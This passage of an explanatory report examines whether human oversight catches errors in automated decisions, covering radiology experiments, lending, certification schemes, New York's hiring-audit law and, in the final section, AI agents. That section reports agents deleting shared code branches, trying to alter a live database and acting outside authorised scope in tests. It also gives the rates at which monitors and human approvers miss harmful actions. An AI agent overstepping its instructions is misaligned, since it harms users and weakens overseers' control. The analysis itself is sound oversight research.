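| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | 12.2 points higher |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results overall, but radiologists who saw it were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw hardly any explanation. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes in this format. The researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

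The list of possible diagnoses produced the worst results, which is surprising because doctors are trained to compare them. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, but radiologists still tended to choose the first. A list may give the impression that the model has already considered the alternatives.

The percentages for wrong advice come from four to seven cases per format, and the set of cases differed between formats. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps patients directly but gives physicians less practice in noticing the mistakes that remain.

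### Police, exams and public services

Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret because researchers seldom know which outputs were wrong. Without knowing this, they can infer little from an override rate about how many errors people caught.

In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers then decided whether to charge a suspect or release him onto a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's advice, and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It may well have been, but officers would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right. They had the final say, so if they followed a bad score, it was probably because they did not recognise it as bad.

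England's 2020 exam grades went wrong in a different way. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm based on schools' past results to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 16 and 18. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Teachers can be too generous, so the lower grades were not necessarily wrong, but they warranted scrutiny. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's own External Advisory Group had no power to change the algorithm, so its members could not have corrected the grades even if they had found errors.

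A police force with Durham's problem might try training, better information or more time, but none of these would have helped Ofqual's advisers, because they needed authority.

Overseers in the same office may fail both to notice errors and to correct the ones they notice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and the system presented its results in a way that made them difficult to judge. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If an adviser left a wrong category in place, the record would not show whether the adviser had missed the error or had been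 deterred from correcting it.

Researchers who have been able to compare overrides with outcomes have reached different results. In the studies Huq cites, probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them, whereas Green reports that child-protection staff in Allegheny County corrected many of their tool's errors. The difference may lie in what the staff knew, because finding a mistake takes information, such as a family's records, and not just a feeling that a score is too low.

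*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real medical consultations, tested whether physicians who had a chatbot's help simply adopted what it wrote. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it could also mean that physicians ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not measure whether they caught its mistakes.

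### Remedies for over-reliance

After the 2023 mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The experiment did not test these suggestions. Researchers have since tested some such remedies, but many report only overall accuracy, which can rise because people accept more correct advice, even if they catch no more wrong advice.

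**Explanations** have the most mixed record. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) found that they helped, but it studied only four radiologists. A 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, found that wrong recommendations for antidepressants reduced accuracy when they came with an easily understood explanation. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference.

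The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues may explain the disagreement. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations compared with the better party alone, while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, although this second estimate rests on only 24 results and is uncertain. An explanation such as "short employment history" sounds equally sensible whether a loan refusal is right or wrong. A loan officer who later learns that many applicants with short histories repaid their loans can start to recognise when that explanation is a poor reason to refuse. Feedback is therefore a promising remedy, but no experiment in the reanalysis tested its effect directly.

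**Showing uncertainty** also made no significant difference on average in the pooled experiments, and it cannot help with mistakes the system makes confidently. In the 2026 mammogram study, the tool showed scores only for areas it rated at least slightly suspicious, so a cancer it missed had no score to raise doubt.

The effect of training is difficult to assess because some trials train every participant. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants had training in AI, so the trial can test the value of access to a model but not of the training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians also get training, but this concerns their overall performance, not whether they catch errors. There is better evidence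 that professional experience helps. Very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced ones did, but a short course cannot supply that experience.

Warnings are tempting because they are easy to add, but they may only make overseers quicker to override a system, not better at spotting its errors. In a related failure, the JRC's professionals overrode models often, but were no more likely to override a model when they knew it discriminated.

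**Deciding before seeing the output** should help with missed errors. Readers in the 2026 mammogram study found about ten of the 14 cancers when they worked alone, so a reader who commits to an answer first would start from that level. She could still change her mind when the tool disagreed. The experiments described above do not show how often this would happen, because participants never had to commit to an answer immediately before seeing the advice. The procedure also takes as long as doing the work without AI, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. It may be practical only for a sample of cases or for those with the highest stakes.

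**A second reviewer** adds little if the same wrong suggestion misleads both people. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read mammograms in pairs and discuss their disagreements, first without AI and later with it. Both stages used two readers, so the comparison can help assess the effect of AI but not the effect of adding a second reader. A useful test of the AI Act's two-person rule on biometric matches would compare one reviewer with two, and pairs who see each other's answers with pairs who do not.

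**A lower workload** has strong support from common sense but weaker support from experiments. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias, and the case of the overworked Polish advisers is consistent with that. But having too little to do is also dangerous, because overseers can stop paying attention. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

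Changing how overseers spend their time may be better than giving them more of it. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred targeted checks to reading every answer, such as working out where the AI tended to award too many points and looking there. The workshops did not measure whether targeted checks caught more errors.

### When people add value

People are most useful when they are better than the system at the task, or at least at a recognisable part of it. They do not need to be more accurate on average. A loan officer may be worse than the software at predicting default for salaried applicants but much better for people who have just changed jobs, because she can phone the new employer. She would add value if the bank sent her those applications and left the rest to the software.

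The evidence for dividing work in this way is encouraging but very thin. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be negative. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at choosing between options, which is what most oversight consists of.

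The bank would also have to let officers use what they know. The professionals in the JRC's interviews thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than a machine. They may be right, but the same freedom allowed people in the experiment to favour applicants from their own country. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the JRC's work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the results. An officer could then see, for example, that she reverses refusals twice as often for one nationality, and consider why.

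### A study that would settle it for one bank

A bank cannot learn from published averages whether its own officers improve its system's decisions. It could measure how many mistakes they catch by running a test with planted errors. To find out whether their review does more good than harm in real work, it only needs to examine the overrides, because accepting a refusal leaves the number of errors unchanged.

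The bank could therefore collect every refusal that its officers reverse in ordinary work and ask two experienced lenders to decide each case under the bank's lending policy. The lenders should not know what the system recommended or what the officer did. The bank could then use their decisions to judge whether each reversal corrected an error or introduced one.

Suppose the bank collects 1,200 refusals, and officers reverse 54 of them, 30 correctly and 24 wrongly. The net gain of six could easily be luck. If the proportions stayed the same, the bank would need about 7,000 refusals to clearly distinguish the gain from chance. At 600 refusals a day, collecting them would take less than two and a half working weeks, and the lenders would have to examine only the 315 or so reversals.

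They should also examine a random sample of the refusals that officers accepted, to estimate how many errors the officers missed. For some files, another officer should decide without seeing the system's recommendation. The bank would then know how well its officers and the system perform separately and together, a comparison most workplaces have never made. If officers do better alone on some type of application, the bank would know to send those applications to them.

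To test a remedy, the bank could assign files at random to the old screen or a new one, for example one that asks the officer for her own decision first. To test feedback or training, the bank would have to randomly assign officers instead of files, because an officer would apply what she learned to all her later files. With only 13 officers, one unusually good officer could decide the result. The provider could help by pooling officers from several of its customers.

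The lending policy would still be the standard of correctness, and it may be mistaken. The bank could check this by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly refuse and seeing who repays. Officers would then get feedback on refusals, which they now lack. But some of these borrowers would fall into unmanageable debt, so the bank would have to keep the loans small and bear the losses itself.

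## Whether a certificate can show what happens in use

A bank that ran such a study would learn whether its officers improve lending decisions, but its applicants and other banks considering the same software would not. Certification is supposed to give outsiders this knowledge without each having to run a study. How well it does so depends on how hard it is for a bank with poor oversight to get a certificate.

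### What a certificate tells outsiders

Cihon and colleagues describe two problems that arise when a seller knows more than a buyer. In the "selection problem", the buyer cannot tell a good supplier from a bad one. In the "monitoring problem", the buyer has chosen a supplier but cannot tell whether it is keeping to the agreement.

Suppose two firms sell loan software. One spent a year testing its review screen with loan officers and fixing whatever made them overlook mistakes. The other built a similar-looking screen in a month and charges less. Banks that cannot tell the screens apart will buy the cheaper one, and the careful firm will have wasted its year. A certificate that only the careful firm could get would let it charge for the work. Cihon and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may be more motivated to meet ethical standards if they can prove to customers who care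 that they meet them.

This argument works better for banks than for applicants. Someone who needs a mortgage compares interest rates and rarely knows how any lender oversees its software. Certification helps applicants mainly if someone with more influence, such as a regulator, penalises banks that cannot get a certificate.

The certificate also has to be difficult for bad banks to get. Suppose officers review refusals properly at half of all banks, and every bank applies for a certificate. If the assessor only reads documents, perhaps 95 per cent of the good banks and 80 per cent of the bad ones will pass, since a bank can write a protocol without following it. A loan applicant who sees a certificate should then raise her estimate of the chance that the bank reviews refusals properly from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. If the assessor also examines logs and tests officers, so that 90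 per cent of the good banks and 20 per cent of the bad ones pass, her estimate should rise to 82 per cent.

### Inaccurate certificates and mistaken criteria

Cihon and colleagues call an inaccurate certificate "symbol-substance decoupling". It can happen without anyone lying, for example if the assessor visits in a quiet week and interviews only the two most conscientious officers. An assessor could also wrongly fail a small lender whose only officer reads every file with care, because she has never written her method down.

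Several precautions make inaccurate certificates less likely. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who collect their own evidence. Failing should have serious enough consequences to give applicants a reason to change, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that it deters good applicants. Cihon and colleagues also cite studies in which firms with higher revenues were more likely to put a certificate's requirements into practice, because they could afford to. A certificate for oversight may therefore partly reflect a bank's wealth.

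Cihon and colleagues trace the other failure, in which criteria miss their purpose ("means-ends decoupling"), to at least three mistakes. A rule that officers must spend ten minutes on every refusal could involve all three. It is too uniform, because an application with one missing payslip may need two minutes and a business loan an hour. It can cause harm elsewhere if the bank finds the time by moving staff away from appeals. And it can prevent better arrangements, such as sending officers only the types of application they judge better than the software does.

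To avoid these mistakes, Cihon and colleagues suggest relying less on rigid rules and more on changing an organisation's internal culture. But for oversight, this makes inaccurate certificates more likely, because an assessor can check a ten-minute requirement against a time stamp but has no such check for "enough time, in the officer's judgement". A scheme could partly avoid this problem by requiring a result, such as a minimum detection rate in a test with planted errors, and letting the bank decide how to achieve it.

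### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

The best-known international certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which the organisation handles its AI. The standard follows the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as older ISO management standards (Gierl 2026, *ISO 42001*). Its main clauses are mandatory, and an annex lists 38 controls. An organisation must also determine its role for each AI system in scope, such as developer or user.

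SureCloud, which sells compliance software, lists human oversight among the subjects of these controls, along with governance, data, the model life cycle and monitoring. Even a written policy on oversight would be progress for many organisations. BSI, which sells certification, cites a 2025 report on corporate governance of AI in which only 13 per cent of companies had a policy to help ensure human oversight.

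Organisations do not have to apply every control. According to the consultancy RiskProfs, they select the controls that fit their risks, justify leaving out the others and record these decisions in a "Statement of Applicability". Matt Davies of SureCloud says that his company regularly sees half of the controls marked "not applicable" without supporting evidence, and that auditors look for this first. A bank buying software from a certified firm should therefore ask for the statement as well as the certificate, and check what the firm recorded about oversight.

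Even a certificate that covers every control would not certify the oversight of the loan system. If the software firm holds the certificate as a developer, the certificate covers how the firm builds software, not how the bank's officers use it. If the bank holds it and has 40 AI systems, the auditor may have examined the records of only a few. A management system can also work as intended while oversight is poor. Suppose an internal review finds that officers spend 40 seconds on each refusal. The bank records the problem, appoints someone to fix it and sets a deadline in six months. This is how a management system is meant to work, but in the meantime officers still spend only 40 seconds on each of 600 applicants a day.

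Certifiers openly acknowledge these limits. BSI states in an information sheet that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. It describes the standard as a foundation that includes human oversight, which is fair as long as nobody assumes the standard is sufficient on its own.

### What happened under New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. Employers who use a covered tool must hire an auditor every year to compare how it treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The audits look for bias in a tool's results and do not test whether recruiters catch its mistakes, so the law provides little direct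 evidence about human oversight, but it does provide some evidence of what happens when employers must hire an assessor and publish the findings.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. They checked 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each.

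| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell students, and the searchers could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

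The other employers, whose documents are missing, may have broken the law, but they may also not use such a tool, have decided that the law does not cover them, or have hidden their audits in obscure parts of their websites. *Null Compliance* uses the term in its title for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is disobeying the law or is simply outside it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

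The published results look suspiciously good. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. In the US, a ratio below 0.8 is treated as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market fail this test. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

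Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because the maximum fine under the law is $547,500 a year, while a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers protection from liability for what they disclose. A scheme that made banks publish how many planted errors their officers missed would face the same problem, because rejected applicants could use the figure in court. If the scheme were voluntary, banks with poor results would probably be the first to leave.

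### How a claim of human discretion avoids an audit

The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, whether software meets this standard depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. For example, a company might consider a hiring tool's score along with an interview and past experience.

| How the company uses the score | Does the law cover the tool? |
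|---|---|
| The score alone decides | Yes |
| The score counts for 40 per cent, the interview and experience for 30 each | Yes |
| All three count equally | No, unless the score overrules the others |
| A low score overrules a recruiter who liked the candidate | Yes |
| The recruiter weighs everything as she sees fit | It depends on how she actually uses the score |

Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. In the last row, the company would have to know how its recruiters think to say whether the law applies. It can more easily declare that they use their own judgement, and *Null Compliance* found no formal way for anyone to challenge that claim. If the recruiters actually follow the score nearly every time, a tool the law was meant to cover goes unaudited because the company claimed human oversight. The EU AI Act's exemption for systems with "proper human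 review" carries a similar risk.

A better rule would require the employer to prove its claim, for example by comparing recruiters' choices with and without the score. If the choices differ greatly, the tool substantially influences hiring, regardless of the company's policy.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether a bias audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process, including the people. This could change the result. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, people who saw grades from a fair model still favoured applicants from their own country, so an audit of the model alone would have missed this bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 bias audits, all that they knew to be public by early November 2024. They note that some auditors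 themselves have argued that the audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring tools.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. The city department had checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

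Candidates could complain through the city's helpline, but when the Comptroller's staff called it with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

Both accounts come from firms with a commercial interest, since DLA Piper advises employers and Timko and Schmidt's firm carries out bias audits. The potential violations are also unproven. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It may still become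 stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a commissioner with an early interest in algorithmic decisions.

The comparison is still relevant to certification because two public bodies examined the same published documents and came to very different conclusions, neither of which required observing a recruiter at work. If reviewers can miss this much in documents like these, an applicant should not assume that a certificate's assessor has read the bank's documents closely.

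### What the certifier of PIP's implants had to inspect

Medical devices offer an older and more serious precedent. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade material. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them by the time they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The implants had a certificate, and Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains that PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system.

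Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that TÜV would have seen that PIP was not using medical-grade silicone if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices at PIP's premises.

In its 2017 ruling on the case, the CJEU held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records, though it did have to act on evidence that something was wrong. According to *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017), the court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the end user, but left national courts to decide whether they are directly liable to that user. A patient could therefore rely on a certificate meant to protect her even though nobody had been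 obliged to open an implant. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) notes that the case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's rules on medical devices.

For human oversight, the bank's procedures correspond to PIP's quality system, and the time stamps on officers' decisions correspond to the invoices. The time stamps and invoices are harder to tidy up for a visit because they are ordinary business records that the company did not create for the assessor.

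The comparison is limited because a laboratory can identify the silicone in an implant, but no single sample can establish how attentively an officer reads. An assessor of oversight who is allowed to skip the records and the tests has even less evidence than TÜV had.

### Who pays and who lets the assessor in

PIP chose its own certifier, and the bank would normally do the same. An assessor who fails many clients may lose future business. New York's law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still selects and pays the auditor. The 17 potential violations that the Comptroller identified covered auditor independence, among other subjects. *Null Compliance* cites air quality research that found false or fabricated data from polluting firms and third-party auditors.

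A certification scheme could weaken this dependence by collecting the fees itself and assigning assessors by lot. It could draw only from assessors who know lending, because banks might otherwise object that they could no longer choose one who does. It could also have a second team repeat a few assessments without warning and publish how often the two teams disagree.

Access is a separate difficulty. *Null Compliance* observes that an auditor hired by an employer usually cannot see inside the vendor's software or its training data. An assessor hired by the vendor can study the software but has no right to enter the employer's offices. Human oversight depends on both the software and the workplace, so an assessor judging the loan system would need the software firm's test results, the bank's rota and logs, and permission to watch officers at work. The sales contract could grant all of this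 in advance, but a software firm that insists on it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Being watched also changes how people work. Officers who know an assessor is in the room will probably open every file. Logs from the months before the visit are therefore better evidence of normal practice than the visit itself. The visit is more useful for finding out why the logs look as they do.

### Updates, expiry and withdrawal

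Suppose the assessor visits in January, finds 13 officers with ten minutes for each refusal and issues a certificate. In February the bank moves nine of them to another department. If the next visit is a year away, the remaining four will have just over three minutes for each refusal for 11 months, and nothing on the certificate will change. If the provider also updates the software every month, by the next visit the officers could be overseeing its eleventh new version, which may make different mistakes from the ones they learned to recognise.

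Rules for certifiers already provide some tools for checking what happens in use. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers surveillance audits between full assessments, special audits, recertification, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates, according to iTeh Standards. It also covers how to calculate the length of an audit, which limits how far certifiers can compete on speed.

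Surveillance would work better for oversight if certain events triggered it, in addition to scheduled checks. The bank could be required to notify the certifier when the provider changes the model, when the number of officers falls by more than a fifth, or when the median time per file drops below an agreed level. The certifier could then review the logs remotely and visit only if it had doubts. The bank may be tempted not to report such changes, so concealing one should be grounds for withdrawing the certificate.

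A public register should keep listing withdrawn and expired certificates, with the reasons, so that outsiders can find out about them. Otherwise a bank that loses its certificate will disappear from the list, and applicants will not be able to tell it from banks that never sought one. New York has no central collection of bias audits, which is why the students had to search company websites.

### Laws on auditors in California and Illinois

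Some American states have started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on third-party AI audits, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). One requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit.

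According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the client a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, or take on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for prosecution or other enforcement. State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

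Earlier drafts barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version mentions neither period. An auditor could therefore discuss a job with a client days after giving it a favourable report, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

The register may also miss voluntary certificates. According to a California Assembly analysis, the 2025 draft covered only audits required by state law. If the final definition is equally narrow, someone who certifies a bank's oversight at the bank's request will not need to register.

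Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. When audits are required by law, auditors depend less on persuading companies that an audit is worth having, though companies may still look for a lenient one. Cihon and colleagues report that mandatory certification programmes achieve higher compliance than voluntary ones, although voluntary programmes are sometimes more cost-effective. But an audit improves oversight only if its criteria cover the people doing the overseeing.

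### What data would show that certification works

To find out whether certified systems are better overseen, researchers would need to give the same test to overseers at certified and uncertified organisations. For example, they could plant 60 errors among ordinary loan applications at each of 30 certified and 30 uncertified banks, then publish the detection rates, the false override rates and the time officers spent on each file. If banks' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, this study would have a fair chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for certified banks, but would probably miss a five-point one.

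A difference between certified and uncertified banks would show that the certificate carries information, which is what a buyer needs. It would not establish that certification improves oversight, because better-run banks may be more likely to apply. To test that, a scheme with 60 willing banks could pick 30 at random to certify this year and ask the rest to wait. If all 60 took the same test at the end of the year and the certified banks did better by more than chance would explain, the advantage would probably come from certification.

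There is little sign that anyone has published either comparison for human oversight of AI. The nearest evidence concerns other subjects, not whether a person notices a wrong output. The studies of ISO 14001 that Cihon and colleagues cite link certification to environmental practices, and there is similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality management. New York's published audits measure bias in software.

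Certifiers could publish figures they already have on how many organisations applied, how many failed and on which requirements, and how many later lost their certificates. If a scheme has certified 200 organisations and never refused or withdrawn a certificate over human oversight, either oversight is good at every organisation that applied or the assessors are missing cases where it is poor.

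## Whether people can oversee systems that act faster than they can review

A loan officer can spend ten minutes reviewing a refusal because it doesn't have to be issued immediately. There is less time to review the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take sequences of actions, such as searching records, sending messages or running programs, with little or no human input between steps. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast, Johann Laux pointed out that when a system acts on its own recommendations, there may be nobody "in the loop", and the person is "on the loop" instead. A person on the loop can still step in if they notice a problem before the agent has finished.

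### What full review would cost

Suppose the bank uses AI agents to manage its existing loans. They answer customers' messages, look up accounts, change payment dates, send letters and pay refunds, and together they take 20,000 actions a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each action, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours a day. Few people can concentrate on such work for a whole shift. If each reviewer manages six hours a day, the bank needs 28 reviewers.

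An agent that could act every five seconds but waits 30 seconds for each approval takes 35 seconds per action, so it works at a seventh of its speed. More reviewers would not remove this delay, because the agent chooses its next step only after the current one is approved, and a second reviewer has nothing to review in the meantime.

The bank will therefore probably review only some of the actions, chosen at random or flagged by a monitoring program. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has such a monitor, which checks actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. The table assumes that the bank's monitor has the same error rates and that 20 of the day's 20,000 actions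 would harm a customer, for instance by sending her refund to someone else.

| What staff review | Actions a day | Time for each | Staff needed | Harmful actions they see, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 28 | 20 |
| A random 5 per cent | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 2 | about 1 |
| Actions the monitor flags | about 97 | 5 minutes | 2 | about 17 |

A random sample does little for individual customers, and more than a third of daily samples would contain no harmful action. Sampling is better at revealing a general fault. If a bad update raised the number of harmful actions to 200 a day, the sample would contain about ten of them, and somebody would probably notice by the evening, though too late to protect that day's customers.

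Reviewing flagged actions looks much better, but about 80 of the 97 flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer who dismisses false alarms all day may start to dismiss real ones. Nobody would see the three or so harmful actions that the monitor missed. That estimate is rough, because with only 52 test cases the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. To find out how many harmful actions it misses, the bank would also have to sample the actions that the monitor let through.

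Both shortcuts can also hide how actions combine. Looking up a customer's debts and then writing to her about them at the address on file are two ordinary steps, but together they are harmful if the address is her former husband's. The bank could sample whole tasks instead of single actions. If a task takes about 40 actions, the same two reviewers could read 25 tasks a day. They would understand each task better but see far fewer kinds of task.

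### How people respond to requests for approval

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because they use agents heavily. Claude Code traditionally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate alone proves little, so Anthropic also tested whether people noticed a dangerous command.

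In one study, researchers hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 per cent), while an automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

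The testers caught only six commands that the monitor allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. This is stronger evidence than the approval rate against having people approve every step. But the testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that did well. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the testers and the monitor would each have stopped in this test.

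Anthropic's evidence from real use is less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the monitor. Users may choose different settings for different kinds of work, and a model, not a person, graded the harm.

Many programmers had stopped approving individual steps before Anthropic made the monitor the default in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that in practice let the agent run almost any command. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and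 more experienced users gave it more autonomy.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* reports that sessions with an automated reviewer stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. People do not always check the finished work either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found no recorded human reviewer for 44.3 per cent of them. The sample is small, and people may have read some of the changes without being recorded as reviewers.

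This is often acceptable for programmers because they keep earlier versions of their files and can restore them. The bank can't unsend a letter, so it has less reason to copy their habits.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In reviewing loan refusals, the main question is whether the decision is right, but a reviewer of an agent's actions also has to check whether anybody authorised them. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to cancel her job on a shared computer system. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. The company's incident log also includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that tried to alter a live database.

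In 2026, agents also acted outside their authorised scope while AI developers were testing them. These incidents do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use. But they happened in tests, which developers have good reason to watch closely, so the bank should not rely on written instructions alone to keep its agents within scope. It needs a limit that the agents cannot change, and someone who finds out when an agent reaches it.

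### Human approval for consequential actions

One response is to have a person review only actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. A bank can correct a payment date that its agent set wrongly, but if the agent wrongly tells a credit agency that a customer has defaulted, she may lose a flat before anyone corrects the record. If 200 of the 20,000 daily actions were of this second kind, three people could split them and spend five minutes on each, without reading thousands of harmless requests in between.

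The behaviour of Claude Code's users offers some support for this. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a particular command. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't establish that they would catch a dangerous one, since they may have rejected many as a matter of taste. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

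The bank has to decide in advance which actions belong on the list, and harm can build up from actions that look too small to include. An agent that wrongly adds a €2 fee to 9,000 accounts has taken 9,000 minor, reversible actions. The bank could require approval whenever agents make the same change to more than, say, 100 accounts.

A certificate for this arrangement would have to cover the list of actions that need approval and the reasons for it. The assessor should try to make the agent carry out a listed action without approval. The assessor should also plant dangerous requests both early and late in a reviewer's shift, because a short test would not reveal the decline from 17 to 5 per cent.

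### Automated monitors that alert people

Software can check every action without getting tired. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenAI, argue that agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, so automated review should be one of several layers of protection. According to OpenAI's documentation, its automated reviewer is a separate agent that answers requests that would otherwise go to a person, and using it gives the agent making the requests no additional permissions.

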